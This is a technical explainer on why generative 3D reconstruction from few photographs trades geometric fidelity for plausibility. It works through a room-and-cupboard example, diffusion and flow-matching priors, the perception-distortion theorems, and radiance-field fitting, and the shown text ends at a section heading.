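# Plausibility versus geometric fidelity in generative 3D scene reconstruction

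## What photographs fix about a scene and what they leave open

3D reconstruction computes a three-dimensional model of a place or an object from photographs. A computer can render this scene model (turn it into an image) from any camera position. An image rendered from a position where nobody took a photograph is called a novel view. Virtual reality and robotics both use such models. Reconstruction is mostly measurement when there are hundreds of overlapping photographs, but not when there are only two or three, because large parts of the scene then appear in one photograph or in none. *VisDom* (2026), a method for reconstruction from few views, calls the problem ill-posed in this case, meaning that the data do not determine a single answer.

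Since about 2023, researchers have been filling the gaps with generative models, neural networks that learn from large image collections to produce new, realistic images. Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026), whose system *GeoVerse* is a recent example, describe the task as reconciling faithful reconstruction of what the photographs show with plausible completion of what they do not. Anyone can check a visible surface against the photographs, but a completed surface only has to look right, which it can do while being metres from its true position.

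### Why one photograph loses depth

A pinhole camera is a dark box with a tiny hole in one side. From each point of the scene a single ray passes through the hole and strikes the far side of the box, and the rays together form an image. Let $Z$ be a point's distance into the scene, $X$ its distance to the right of the camera's axis, and $f$ the focal length, which is the distance from the hole to the image. The triangle between the hole and the scene point has the same shape as the small one inside the box, so the point lands at

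$$x = f\,\frac{X}{Z}.$$

Suppose $f$ is 1,000 pixels (engineers often measure focal length in pixel widths so that $x$ is also in pixels). A point 1 m to the right and 4 m away lands 250 pixels from the centre of the image. So does a point 1.5 m to the right and 6 m away, and every other point on the same line through the hole. The photograph records a direction and a colour, but the division by $Z$ loses the distance. The textbook chapter *Pinhole Image Formation and linear perspective* gives the example of *The Lord of the Rings*, where film-makers placed actors at different distances from the camera so that they pass for a wizard and hobbits side by side.

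People and software judge depth from single pictures by using knowledge of the world, for example that doors are about two metres high and floors are flat. A network that estimates depth from one image learns this kind of prior from its training images, and the prior can lead to errors. *The 3D Mirage* (2025) tested six such networks on optical illusions and on views with little surrounding context, and all six predicted relief that was not there.

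### How two photographs recover it

Now add a second camera, a distance $B$ to the right of the first and pointing the same way. $B$ is the baseline. Seen from there, the same point is only $X - B$ to the right, so it lands at $f(X-B)/Z$. The difference between the two image positions is the disparity, $d = fB/Z$, and turning the formula round gives the depth:

$$Z = \frac{f\,B}{d}, \qquad \text{depth} = \frac{\text{focal length} \times \text{baseline}}{\text{disparity}}.$$

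The simplest form of triangulation calculates a point's distance from its disparity, which is how far it shifts between two photographs. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a baseline of half a metre, a mark on a wall that shifts by 125 pixels is 4 m away, and one that shifts by 83 pixels is 6 m away. Precision falls with distance. At 4 m, a one-pixel error in the disparity changes the estimated distance by about 3 cm. At 40 m, the disparity is only 12.5 pixels, and the same error can change the estimate by 3.5 m.

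The formula uses no knowledge of doors or floors. Bela Julesz showed that human vision can also see depth without such knowledge. He copied a field of random dots, shifted a square patch sideways in the copy, and showed one version to each eye. Each image alone is noise, but viewed together they show a square floating in front of a background.

Triangulation requires matching a pixel in one photograph to the pixel in the other that shows the same point. The point must lie on the ray through its pixel, and that ray appears as a line in the other photograph, so software searches along the line by comparing small patches of image. The textbook chapter *Stereo Vision* lists problems with this search. Many patches match equally well on blank plaster, highlights on shiny surfaces move when the camera moves, and some points have no match because an object blocks the other camera's view.

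The formula also assumes a known baseline. *Multiple view geometry*, another textbook chapter, explains that when software estimates camera positions from the images alone, it recovers them only up to an overall scale. A one-tenth-scale doll's house photographed from two positions 5 cm apart yields the same pair of pictures as the full-size house photographed from positions 50 cm apart.

### A room with a cupboard in it

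A room is photographed from two positions half a metre apart, both 4 m from the back wall. A tall, freestanding cupboard, 1.2 m wide and half a metre deep, hides part of that wall. Its front is 2 m from the cameras and centred between them. The hidden part of the wall could be flat, or it could open into an alcove 1.5 m wide whose far side is 6 m from the cameras.

The front of the cupboard and most of the wall appear in both photographs. If these surfaces have enough texture to match, triangulation measures their depth from how far they shift between the two pictures, which is 250 pixels for the cupboard and 125 for the wall. This evidence is strong, and every additional photograph that shows the same surface strengthens it.

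On each side of the cupboard, a half-metre-wide band of wall is visible to only one camera because the cupboard blocks the other's view. A single photograph records the colour and direction of each point in the band, but provides no disparity from which to calculate its depth. If the surface in the middle of the band were closer than about 2.7 m, the cupboard would not hide it and it would appear in both photographs. The photographs therefore set a minimum depth but no maximum. It is reasonable to assume that the band continues the adjacent wall, but the photographs do not establish this.

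The 1.9 m wide stretch of wall that neither photograph shows is an unobserved region. The photographs only rule out anything there that would stick out far enough to appear in them. The region could be a flat wall, or it could have the alcove, a window or a stack of boxes. Apart from faint clues such as light spilling out of the alcove, the two versions of the room produce identical photographs.

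Unobserved regions often make up most of what a method must reconstruct. *RecGen3D* (2026), for example, reconstructs single objects from two input views, which leave more than half of the object's surface unseen. *ORCA* (2026) repairs small gaps from the colour and depth already recovered around them and reserves generation for larger unseen regions. This is sensible, but size is only a rough guide to how far the surroundings determine what a gap contains, because a narrow gap can hide a deep recess.

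Bayes' rule puts the predicament exactly. The posterior, the probability distribution over possible scenes given the photographs, is

$$p(\text{scene} \mid \text{photographs}) \;\propto\; p(\text{photographs} \mid \text{scene}) \times p(\text{scene}).$$

The flat wall and the alcove explain the photographs equally well, so the likelihood is the same for both. Their relative odds therefore depend only on the prior, $p(\text{scene})$, which is how common flat walls and alcoves are in general. A better lens or matching algorithm would not change these odds, but a third photograph from beside the cupboard, looking behind it, would show which one is there.

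### What fills the gap

A scene can be modelled as a mesh, which is a surface made of small triangles; a radiance field, which is a function that gives a colour and a density for every point in space; or Gaussian splats, which are a large collection of soft coloured blobs. *Advances in Neural Rendering*, a survey, describes how radiance fields are usually fitted: a program renders the model from the positions of the input photographs, compares the results with the photographs and adjusts the model to shrink the difference. Fitting alone does not determine what the model contains where no photograph shows the scene, such as behind a cupboard. *FixAnything* (Vuong, Ramanan and Narasimhan, 2026), which presents a system for cleaning up faulty renderings, lists the defects that appear when there are few photographs: stray floating blobs from splats, fog from radiance fields, distorted textures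 on meshes and holes in point clouds. These defects are at least easy to recognise as errors.

A generative model replaces the fog with something that looks like a wall. The commonest kind is a diffusion model. During training, a program takes a real image $x_0$ and mixes in random noise $\epsilon$ to a chosen degree,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 (almost the clean image) to nearly 0 (almost pure static). The network receives the noisy image and the noise level and learns to predict the noise. To produce a new image, the program starts from pure static, subtracts a little of the predicted noise, adds a smaller dose of fresh noise, and repeats until a picture has formed. Other static gives another picture. Most systems run this loop on a compressed version of the image, because that is much cheaper.

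Flow matching also turns noise into images, but along straighter paths. Training blends an image $z_0$ linearly with noise $\epsilon$, $z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\epsilon$, and the network learns the velocity $\epsilon - z_0$, the direction and speed at which the blend moves from image towards noise. Many different pairs of image and noise can produce the same blend, so the network learns their average velocity at each point, as *How Generative Models Generate* (2026), an introductory guide, explains. Generation starts from noise and follows the learned velocities backwards to an image. In this basic form, all the randomness comes from the starting noise.

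Without extra input, either kind of model can produce any picture that resembles its training images. Conditioning narrows the range by giving the network extra input at every step, in training and in use, so that it learns to produce images that fit that input. For scenes, the extra input is the photographs, their camera positions and the camera position for the new view. *ReconFusion* (2023), an early such system, learns the distribution $p(x \mid x^{\text{obs}}, \pi^{\text{obs}}, \pi)$, where $x$ is the new view, $x^{\text{obs}}$ the photographs, $\pi^{\text{obs}}$ their camera positions and $\pi$ the new one. Its stated rationale is that a model that has learned to predict the back of an object from its front can guide the reconstruction towards a plausible scene. *CAT3D* (2024) generates several new views at once, so that the model can produce each one with the others taken into account.

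Such a model returns a sharp picture of a wall, or sometimes of an alcove, when asked for a view from beside the cupboard. At best, the picture is one sample from the posterior, which is no more informative than the prior behind the cupboard. *Generative AI and diffusion*, a textbook chapter on these methods, states that the detail they add is plausible but not measured, and that a second run gives a different, equally valid answer, which makes the spread between runs a useful gauge of uncertainty.

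### Plausible, consistent, faithful

Three properties of an output are easy to confuse. Plausibility is how much it looks like something that could exist, judged without knowing the actual scene. Consistency is whether several views could all show one rigid scene. Geometric fidelity is how closely the reconstructed surfaces match the actual ones in position and shape.

| Output | Plausible | Consistent | Faithful |
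|---|---|---|---|
| Flat wall at 4 m in every view | yes | yes | no, 2 m out |
| Alcove 6 m away in every view | yes | yes | yes |
| Flat wall in one view, alcove in the next | yes, view by view | no | no |
| Scattered points on the alcove's surfaces, gaps between them | no | yes | yes, where there are points |

If the room had a flat wall instead, the fidelity entries in the top two rows would swap, and the plausibility and consistency entries would stay the same. Judging plausibility means comparing an image with images in general, and judging consistency means comparing the views with one another, so neither involves the room itself.

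Actual outputs fit several of these rows. Vuong and colleagues describe a generated video in which a tree-like shape looks plausible in each frame but is inconsistent across frames, drifting in position and shape. *World Reconstruction From Inconsistent Views* (2026) includes a case that is consistent but inaccurate. A video model added a street lamp when it returned to a place it had already shown. Several frames contained the lamp, the reconstruction aligned them, and the lamp became a solid part of the 3D scene, visible from both the earlier and the later viewpoint.

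A program can produce a 3D shape even when the images don't support one. In *Can These Views Be One Scene?*, Paul, Kaushik and Yuille (2026) gave reconstruction networks photographs of unrelated places, copies of a single photograph, and random noise. The networks could return dense geometry for all of them.

### Invented and contradicting content

A system has to fill in the space behind the cupboard. Whether it generates a flat wall or an alcove, the result is invented content, which the photographs do not determine and which may be right or wrong. Contradicting content conflicts with what the photographs show. Examples are an alcove 3 m wide, whose opening would extend past the hidden stretch into wall that the cameras recorded as flat, and a cupboard placed half a metre to the left of its actual position.

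Stern, Sobol and Litany (2025), in *Appreciate the View*, built a test set that separates what a source image shows from what it leaves hidden. For each pair of viewpoints on 40 scanned objects, they worked out which parts of the new view were already visible in the source image. They then used an image model to repaint only the hidden parts, to make acceptable examples, or only the visible parts, to make unacceptable ones. A new view can therefore count as correct even if its hidden parts differ from the real object. Whether it should depends on the use, because such differences hardly matter for a film set but matter a good deal for a robot about to drive behind a cupboard.

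Conditioning a generative model on photographs makes it less likely to produce content that contradicts them, but does not rule it out. Vuong and colleagues mark the clean video frames that their model should leave unchanged. When they left one clean frame unmarked, the model painted over it and removed a wet-floor sign that was plainly visible.

Medical imaging research drew a similar distinction earlier. *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (2020) separates errors in the part of an image that the scanner's measurements stably determine from errors in the part they leave undetermined. Forcing the image to agree with the measurements can correct only the first kind. Photography is more complicated than the linear scanners in that analysis, because opaque surfaces block one another, but the same practical limit applies. A program can detect content that contradicts the photographs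 by rendering the scene model from the original camera positions and comparing the results with them, but content invented to fill in what the photographs leave open passes this check whether or not it is correct.

Papers often use "hallucination" for all of this, with different meanings. In *Dehallu3D* (2026), hallucinations are odd holes and protrusions that contradict the input. *UMAMI* (2025) uses the verb approvingly, for filling unseen regions with plausible content. *The 3D Mirage* uses the term for false relief on flat or nearly flat surfaces. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) distinguishes artifacts that a viewer can often spot in the output alone from details that look reasonable but disagree with the actual instance. It finds the second kind by comparing the output with ground truth, an independent record of what was there.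 By that test, the flat wall is a hallucination in the room with the alcove and a correct reconstruction in the room without one, although the same model produced it from the same two photographs.

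## What the training objective rewards

Training adjusts a network to improve a score, called the training objective. The choice of objective determines what the network puts behind the cupboard. Suppose that 60% of the rooms that could have produced the two photographs have a flat wall 4 m from the cameras, and 40% have an alcove whose far side is 6 m away. We can use these made-up percentages to work out the best answer under each objective.

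### Squared error produces an average

The simplest objective is squared error. The network outputs a depth, a program subtracts the true depth and squares the difference, and training lowers the average of these squares over many rooms. Let $X$ be the true depth, $y$ the photographs, and $\mu = E[X \mid y]$ the average depth over all the rooms that fit the photographs. Then for any answer $a$,

$$E[(X-a)^2 \mid y] = E[(X-\mu)^2 \mid y] + (\mu - a)^2.$$

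The first term is the same whatever the network predicts, and the second is zero when $a = \mu$. The prediction that minimizes the expected squared error is therefore the average, $0.6 \times 4 + 0.4 \times 6 = 4.8$ m, with an error of $0.6 \times 0.8^2 + 0.4 \times 1.2^2 = 0.96$ m². This prediction is never right, because no room in the collection has a wall at 4.8 m.

The same is true of pixels. Averaging a picture of a wall with a picture of an alcove gives a blurred double exposure. Blau and Michaeli (2017) demonstrated this in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* by adding noise to grids of handwritten digits. The denoiser with the lowest squared error returned blurry digits unlike any in the dataset.

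An objective can avoid averaging by rewarding only an exactly right answer. The best answer is then the most likely scene, which in the room example is always the flat wall. Blau and Michaeli also tried this rule. In their data, a blank tile had a probability of one in eleven and each digit image one in 59,400, so as the noise grew, the most likely answer was increasingly often a blank tile. The outputs were sharp, but as a set they no longer resembled the original collection of tiles.

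### How repeated averaging produces a sample

Diffusion models are also trained with a squared-error loss, yet they produce sharp pictures because the noisy input narrows the set of images the network averages over. The network receives the photographs $y$ and a noisy image $x_t$, and predicting the noise in $x_t$ amounts to predicting the clean image $x_0$. The best prediction is $E[x_0 \mid x_t, y]$, the average over only those clean images that fit the photographs and could have produced $x_t$.

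*Provable Statistical Rates for Consistency Diffusion Models* (2024) writes out this average for a model without photographs and a finite training set $x^1, \dots, x^n$. In the notation used above for diffusion it is

$$E[x_0 \mid x_t] = \sum_j w_j\, x^j, \qquad w_j \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x^j - x_t\rVert^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\right).$$

When the noise is strong, all training images have similar weights, so the prediction is blurry. As the noise decreases, the training image nearest to $x_t$ takes almost all the weight and the prediction becomes sharp. A network that matched this formula exactly could only reproduce its training images. Real networks learn a smoother function, but the formula still shows that the prior comes from the training images.

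The average also supplies a direction. *Drift Estimation for Stochastic Differential Equations with Denoising Diffusion Models* (2026) gives the relation, which in the same notation is

$$\nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t \mid y) = \frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,E[x_0 \mid x_t, y] - x_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}.$$

The left side is the score, the direction in which the noisy image's probability, given the photographs, increases fastest. The denoising loop follows the score, and so ends with a draw from the posterior. Because $p(x_t \mid y)$ does not appear in the loss, it is not obvious that minimising the loss leads to the right distribution. Researchers trained conditional models this way before *Conditional Image Generation with Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021) proved that it does. The proof holds only in the limit of unlimited training data and a perfectly minimised loss, so a real model's samples come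 from an approximation to the posterior.

The room example shows how the averages turn into a sample. Here a flow-matching model generates a single number, the hidden depth, from starting noise $\epsilon$ with a standard deviation of 1 m. The table gives the final depth for three starting values, assuming the network has learned its task perfectly.

| Starting noise | One step | Two steps | Very many steps |
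|---|---|---|---|
| −1 m | 4.8 m | 4.1 m | 4 m |
| 0 m | 4.8 m | 4.6 m | 4 m |
| +1 m | 4.8 m | 5.5 m | 6 m |

At the start, the noise carries no information about the room, so a single large step lands on the average of the possible rooms. After half a step, the partly formed depth already leans towards one room or the other, and so does the network's next average. With very many steps, each starting value ends at one of the two rooms. The 60% of random starting values that fall below about 0.25 m end at the flat wall, so the model returns the two rooms in the right proportions.

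### What a draw costs

A draw $\hat X$ from the posterior has the same mean $\mu$ and the same variance as the true depth $X$, and given the photographs the two are independent. Hence

$$E[(X-\hat X)^2 \mid y] = E[(X-\mu)^2 \mid y] + E[(\hat X-\mu)^2 \mid y] - 2\,E[(X-\mu)(\hat X-\mu) \mid y]$$
$$= 2\,E[(X-\mu)^2 \mid y],$$

because independence makes the last term zero. The draw has exactly twice the expected squared error of the average. On the logarithmic scale of PSNR, a score of squared pixel error in decibels where higher is better, a factor of two is a loss of $10\log_{10}2 \approx 3$ dB.

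In the room, the draw matches the truth when both are flat walls ($0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$) or both are alcoves ($0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$). In the other 48% of cases, it is off by 2 m.

| Answer | Depth | Expected squared error | Exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 4.8 m | 0.96 m² | never |
| Likelier scene | 4 m | 1.60 m² | 60% |
| Draw from the posterior | 4 m or 6 m | 1.92 m² | 52% |

The sampled scene has the largest error in the table, and the likelier scene is right more often. Over 100 such rooms, however, sampling matches the real proportions, with about 60 flat walls and 40 alcoves. About 24 of those alcoves are in rooms that have none, and about 24 rooms with alcoves get a flat wall. Anyone comparing the 100 outputs with 100 real rooms, without knowing which output belongs to which room, would find nothing wrong.

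### Blau and Michaeli's theorem

Blau and Michaeli turned this comparison of collections into a definition of realism. An observer sees either a real image or a method's output, with even odds, and guesses which it is. The best possible observer is right with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 d_{TV}(p_X, p_{\hat X})$, where $d_{TV}$ is the total variation distance between the distribution of real images and the distribution of outputs. If the distributions match, the observer can do no better than toss a coin. They then ask how realistic a method can be if its average error, by some measure $\Delta$, must not exceed a limit $D$:

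$$P(D) = \min_{p_{\hat X \mid Y}} d(p_X, p_{\hat X}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad E[\Delta(X,\hat X)] \le D.$$

Here $d$ can be almost any measure of the difference between two distributions. By the theorem, $P(D)$ never rises as $D$ grows, and it is convex if $d$ is convex in its second argument, as the usual choices are. Convexity makes the tradeoff steepest at the ends, so a method that is already very accurate must give up a lot of realism to become slightly more accurate.

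The curve never rises almost by definition, since a looser limit only admits more methods. The paper's more important result is that if the input loses information, no error measure reliably makes the most accurate outputs realistic. Minimizing a measure may produce realistic outputs for one distribution of scenes, but when its best answer is unique, an arbitrarily small change in that distribution can make the outputs stop matching it. Replacing squared error with a better measure of similarity may soften the trade-off but does not remove it.

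Under the theorem, a method well above the curve can still improve in both realism and accuracy. When Blau and Michaeli plotted 16 methods for enlarging small photographs, none combined the lowest errors with the highest realism. Among the methods closest to that combination, the more realistic ones had larger errors. The most realistic methods had a root-mean-square error nearly $\sqrt2$ times the lowest, or nearly the factor of two in squared error.

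Outputs can match the distribution of real scenes with at most twice the minimum mean squared error, and sometimes with much less. Suppose a true depth varies around a known value with a standard deviation of 1 m, and a sensor adds noise of the same size. Multiplying the reading's deviation from the known value by 0.5 gives the posterior mean, with a mean squared error of 0.5 m². Multiplying it by 0.71 gives outputs that vary as much as real depths do, with an error of 0.59 m², whereas a draw from the posterior has an error of 1 m². Rescaling works because the reading contains information about the true depth. In the cupboard example, the photographs are the same for both rooms, so there is nothing to rescale. The only way to return 60 flat walls and 40 alcoves is to pick at random, which doubles the error.

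A method can also blend the average and the draw. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (Chen and Khisti, 2026), which surveys the same trade-off in image and video compression, describes a setting in which perfect realism requires exactly twice the minimum error and such blends give the best compromises. In the room, a half-and-half blend returns 4.4 m or 5.4 m, with an expected squared error of 1.2 m². Neither depth exists in any of the rooms, so this compromise makes sense only for quantities that vary smoothly.

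### Cohen and colleagues' theorem

Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, ask how uncertain a realistic output must be. They measure uncertainty with entropy power, which for a single number is the variance of the Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with the same entropy. The inherent uncertainty of a problem is the entropy power of the truth $X$ given the input $Y$,

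$$N(X \mid Y) = \frac{1}{2\pi e}\, e^{\frac{2}{d} h(X \mid Y)},$$

where $h$ is the entropy and $d$ the number of dimensions, for example the number of pixel values. They also define realism more strictly than Blau and Michaeli. The outputs must match the posterior for each input separately, so perfect quality means drawing from the posterior.

Their result is that perfect perceptual quality costs at least twice the inherent uncertainty. The reason is short. Given the input, the draw and the truth are independent and have the same entropy power, and a standard inequality states that the entropy power of a sum or difference of independent variables is at least the sum of their entropy powers. For Gaussian distributions the cost is exactly twice. Their worked example takes a true value with variance 1, a measurement with noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and a method that answers with the average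 plus random noise of its own:

$$U(P) = N(X \mid Y)\left[1 + \left(P+1-\sqrt{(P+1)^2-1}\right)^2\right], \qquad N(X \mid Y) = \frac{\sigma^2}{1+\sigma^2}.$$

$U(P)$ is the least uncertainty possible when the outputs may differ from the posterior by at most $P$. The square bracket equals 2 at $P=0$, which is perfect quality, and falls towards 1 as $P$ grows. The square on the inner bracket looks like a mistake, because Cohen and colleagues measure the difference with the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the standard formula for that divergence between two Gaussians gives the same expression without the square. The corrected expression also starts at 2 and falls towards 1.

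The theorem assumes that the possible answers form a continuous distribution with finite entropy, and the room is a hard case for this assumption. If each of the two depths has a blur of 1 cm, the inherent uncertainty equals that of a single Gaussian with a standard deviation of about 2 cm, even though the candidates are 2 m apart. This is because the theorem measures uncertainty by entropy power, which depends on how much space the possibilities occupy and hardly at all on the distance between them. The theorem still holds, and the error of a draw has about four times the inherent uncertainty, but squared error is a better measure of the damage to geometric fidelity.

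Cohen and colleagues describe hallucination as a drawback of realistic output, and define it as realistic details that are absent from the true image. This includes both content that contradicts the input and invented content that turns out to be wrong. They tested image-enlarging methods and diffusion models that fill in missing parts of images, and no model had both low uncertainty and high scores on automatic measures of image quality. Their measure of uncertainty, entropy, is very hard to estimate for whole images, so their main plots show an upper bound calculated from the spread of the errors.

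### Larger errors need other causes

Both theorems are about missing information. Where the photographs fully determine the geometry, the posterior has no spread, so sampling from it adds no error. For a visible wall whose depth the photographs fix to within 3 cm, a posterior draw has a typical error of about 4.2 cm, which few users would notice. The trade-off therefore can't explain why a generative model would move such a wall by half a metre.

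Even behind the cupboard, sampling accounts for the smaller part of the error. The root-mean-square error is 0.98 m for the average and 1.39 m for the draw, so changing the objective would remove 0.41 m. The other 0.98 m comes from a wide posterior, and only another photograph would reduce it. Vuong and colleagues measured this variation in their rendering-repair system by running it five times with different starting noise and recording how much each pixel changed. The quarter of pixels that changed least had a PSNR of 25.7 dB against the true images, and the quarter that changed most had 14.4 dB. That 11.3 dB gap is a factor of about 13 in squared error, so how much the model had to guess affected the error far more than the factor of two from sampling.

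A model can also underuse the photographs it has. When Vuong and colleagues removed the marker that identifies clean frames, PSNR fell by 1.3 dB, or about 35% more squared error, although the clean frames were still in the input. Systems that steer an existing image model without retraining it need to compare a candidate clean image with the measurements at each step, and drawing a proper candidate is slow. *Consistency Model is an Effective Posterior Sample Approximation for Diffusion Inverse Solvers* (2024) describes the common shortcut of using the average of the candidates instead. Several scenes may each fit the photographs while their average does not, and the correction then pushes in the wrong direction.

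The prior may come from unrepresentative data. Suppose the model learned the 60:40 odds from a broad collection of homes and is then used in a terrace where 95% of these rooms have alcoves. Its draws are wrong 59% of the time, with an expected squared error of 2.36 m². Draws that used the right odds would have an expected squared error of 0.38 m². This sixfold difference is larger than any that choosing between the average and a draw can cause, and the images look equally good with either set of odds.

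Guidance is a setting that makes a sampler follow its conditioning more strongly than it learned to in training. It usually gives cleaner but less varied pictures, because the outputs cluster around what is typical. If strong guidance shifted the model's odds in the original room from 60:40 to 80:20, the draw would be right 56% of the time instead of 52%, and its average error would fall. But it would do worse on the unusual rooms, missing 80% of the alcoves instead of 60%. Repeated runs would also agree with one another more than the evidence justifies, so the spread between runs would be a less reliable measure of uncertainty.

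Finally, many image models use perceptual or adversarial losses. A perceptual loss compares two images through the internal features that a pretrained network computes from them. Different images can have the same features, and the loss ignores any error that leaves the features unchanged. An adversarial loss trains a second network to tell outputs from real images, and rewards the first network for fooling it. Blau and Michaeli write the combined objective as

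$$\ell = \ell_{\text{distortion}} + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{adv}}.$$

In its basic form, the adversarial term compares the outputs with real images in general, not with the particular scene. A network trained with only that term could ignore the photographs and return an unrelated room without being penalized. When Blau and Michaeli trained digit denoisers with adversarial weights $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.3, the outputs went gradually from blurry and accurate to sharp and inaccurate as the weight increased. The weighting of the two terms is therefore worth checking for any image model, though a moderate adversarial weight is not necessarily a bad choice. One of their denoisers had the same squared error as a rule that picks the most likely answer, and its outputs were far more realistic.

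### Fewer steps, lower error

A generator can run fewer than its full number of steps, and by the room calculation, its output should then stay closer to the average. Vuong and colleagues varied the number of steps in their flow-matching system on test scenes with six input photographs. They reported PSNR and LPIPS, which measures the distance between two images in a neural network's representation (lower is better).

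| Denoising steps | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS | Seconds per clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18.02 | 0.313 | 31 |
| 10 | 17.91 | 0.296 | 62 |
| 25 | 17.75 | 0.289 | 155 |
| 50 | 17.65 | 0.289 | 309 |

Going from 5 to 50 steps makes the images about 9% worse in squared error but better by the perceptual measure. Vuong and colleagues present the table as evidence that five steps are nearly as good as fifty and ten times faster. It also shows the predicted trade-off with the same weights and inputs.

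The effect is much smaller than 3 dB. By the fifth step, a sampler has already moved far from a pure average, as the two-step column for the room suggests. A trained network also makes its own errors, such as consistently placing a wall too near. These errors are no smaller at five steps than at fifty, so they reduce the difference. The gap is small enough that I would want repeated runs before relying on its exact size. The scores are also for images, so they don't show whether the surfaces moved.

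### No way to answer "unknown"

An image generator outputs a colour for every pixel, so it cannot mark a region as missing from the input photographs. A grey patch would simply mean a grey wall. Training doesn't teach it to leave gaps either, because the target images are complete photographs and a blank patch would raise the loss. The blur that squared error produces is the closest it comes to showing uncertainty, and that at least looks wrong to a viewer. A depth map lacks even this sign, since an averaged depth of 4.8 m looks as ordinary as 4 m. Reconstruction by triangulation can leave a hole where it has no matches, but once a generator has painted a wall over the hole, a program that reads only the image cannot distinguish the generated surface from the triangulated ones.

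Unlike image generators, language models can say "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that they guess instead partly because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess never scores worse than abstaining and may score better. The paper proposes deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each mistake and telling the model about the penalty, so that answering is worthwhile only when its confidence is above $t$. At $t = 0.75$ a mistake loses 3 points, so answering "flat wall" with 60% confidence would earn $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$ points on average, against 0 for abstaining. The paper's account of the earlier training stage, where a model learns to predict text, is closer to the image case. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already argued that a model whose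 probabilities match its data will state some falsehoods even under ideal conditions, much as a perfect posterior sampler will put alcoves in some rooms that have none. Changing the scoring is part of the remedy for language models, but an image generator would need a way to abstain before new scoring could reward it for abstaining.

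## Fitting a scene model to photographs

A program that fits a scene model to photographs alone, using nothing learned from other scenes, can still put surfaces in the wrong place. Many generative systems end with the same fitting step and so share its weaknesses.

### From a ray to a pixel

Most radiance fields follow the design that *NeRF* introduced (Mildenhall, Srinivasan et al., 2020). A small neural network takes a position and a viewing direction and returns a colour and a density. Density measures how strongly the material at that position blocks light. It depends only on position, while colour can also change with viewing direction, as a highlight on a varnished door does.

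To render a pixel, the program casts a ray from the camera through that pixel and queries the network at $N$ points along the ray. Point $i$ has colour $\mathbf{c}_i$ and density $\sigma_i$, and lies a distance $\delta_i$ in front of the next point. The colour of the pixel is

$$\hat{C} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} T_i\,\alpha_i\,\mathbf{c}_i, \qquad \alpha_i = 1 - e^{-\sigma_i \delta_i}, \qquad T_i = \prod_{j=1}^{i-1}(1-\alpha_j).$$

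Here $\alpha_i$ is the fraction of light from behind point $i$ that the point blocks, and $T_i$ is the fraction of point $i$'s light that gets past the points in front of it. The program squares the difference between $\hat{C}$ and the pixel's colour in the photograph, then calculates how this error would change with each weight of the network. It shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error and repeats the process with new batches of rays. The loss measures only colour error, so a wrong depth is not penalised unless it changes a rendered colour.

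Suppose a ray ends on a pale wall with a brightness of 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1. Partway through training, the model has the wall in the right place, but it also has a dark haze 1 m from the camera, with a brightness of 0.2, that blocks 10% of the light. The pixel renders too dark, at $0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.83$. Removing the haze, brightening it to 0.9, or brightening the wall to about 0.98 would each correct the pixel, but the last two leave the haze in place.

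### Gaussian splatting

*3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering* (Kerbl, Kopanas et al., 2023) replaced the network with a list of splats, each with a centre, a size and orientation, an opacity, and a colour that can vary with direction. Fitting starts from the sparse points that matching software triangulates while estimating the camera positions. To render a view, the program projects the splats onto the image, sorts them by depth and blends them with the same sum as above, except that $\alpha_i$ is now the splat's opacity multiplied by the height of its projected bell curve at that pixel. The loss combines the absolute colour error with a measure of structural similarity.

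The program also changes the number of splats during fitting. Every 100 steps it finds splats whose positions have large loss gradients, copies the small ones and splits the large ones in two. It deletes splats that have become almost transparent. A finished scene has one to five million splats. Kerbl and colleagues explain that the program must be able to destroy and move geometry as well as create it, because projecting three dimensions onto two is ambiguous and splats may start in the wrong place.

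### A picture in front of every camera

A scene model can reach zero loss with the wrong geometry. Suppose the model of the room with the cupboard consists only of the two photographs, each printed 10 cm wide and placed 10 cm in front of the camera that took it. Every ray from each camera hits exactly the colour that its photograph recorded, so the loss is zero. An accurate model of the room would have a slightly higher loss because it would not reproduce the sensor's noise. Yet the cupboard is 2 m away and the wall is 4 m away, while the model places both at 10 cm. A new camera midway between the original two would point between the prints and capture only empty space.

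A third photograph can reveal the print in front of the first camera. From 20 cm behind that camera, the print would fill the middle third of the frame, with the whole room squeezed into it. This test assumes that the print looks the same from both positions. If its colours can change with viewing direction, each point on it can match the colour needed in every photograph.

If a model's colours can vary freely enough with viewing direction, almost any shape can reproduce the photographs. Zhang, Riegler and colleagues (2020), in *NeRF++*, called this the shape-radiance ambiguity, radiance being the light that leaves a surface in a given direction. They fixed the geometry to a plain sphere and trained only the colours on 50 images of a toy bulldozer. The sphere reproduced those images very well but failed on new views. *Addressing the Shape-Radiance Ambiguity in View-Dependent Radiance Fields*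 (2022) illustrates the same problem with a single point on a false surface that matches the images from three cameras, although their rays would end at three different places in the real scene.

Ordinary radiance fields usually avoid fitting the photographs with a wrong surface. The colour on such a surface would have to change abruptly with viewing direction, and the network of Mildenhall and colleagues represents such changes poorly because the direction enters near the last layer and only in a coarse encoding. Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by feeding position and direction into the first layer in equal detail. On three scenes, PSNR for views outside the range of the input cameras fell by 2.2 to 6.8 dB. Avoiding wrong surfaces is therefore a side effect of the network's design, and *VDN-NeRF* (2023) argues that the ambiguity between shape and colour remains whenever the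 directional colour has enough capacity.

### Fog and floating fragments

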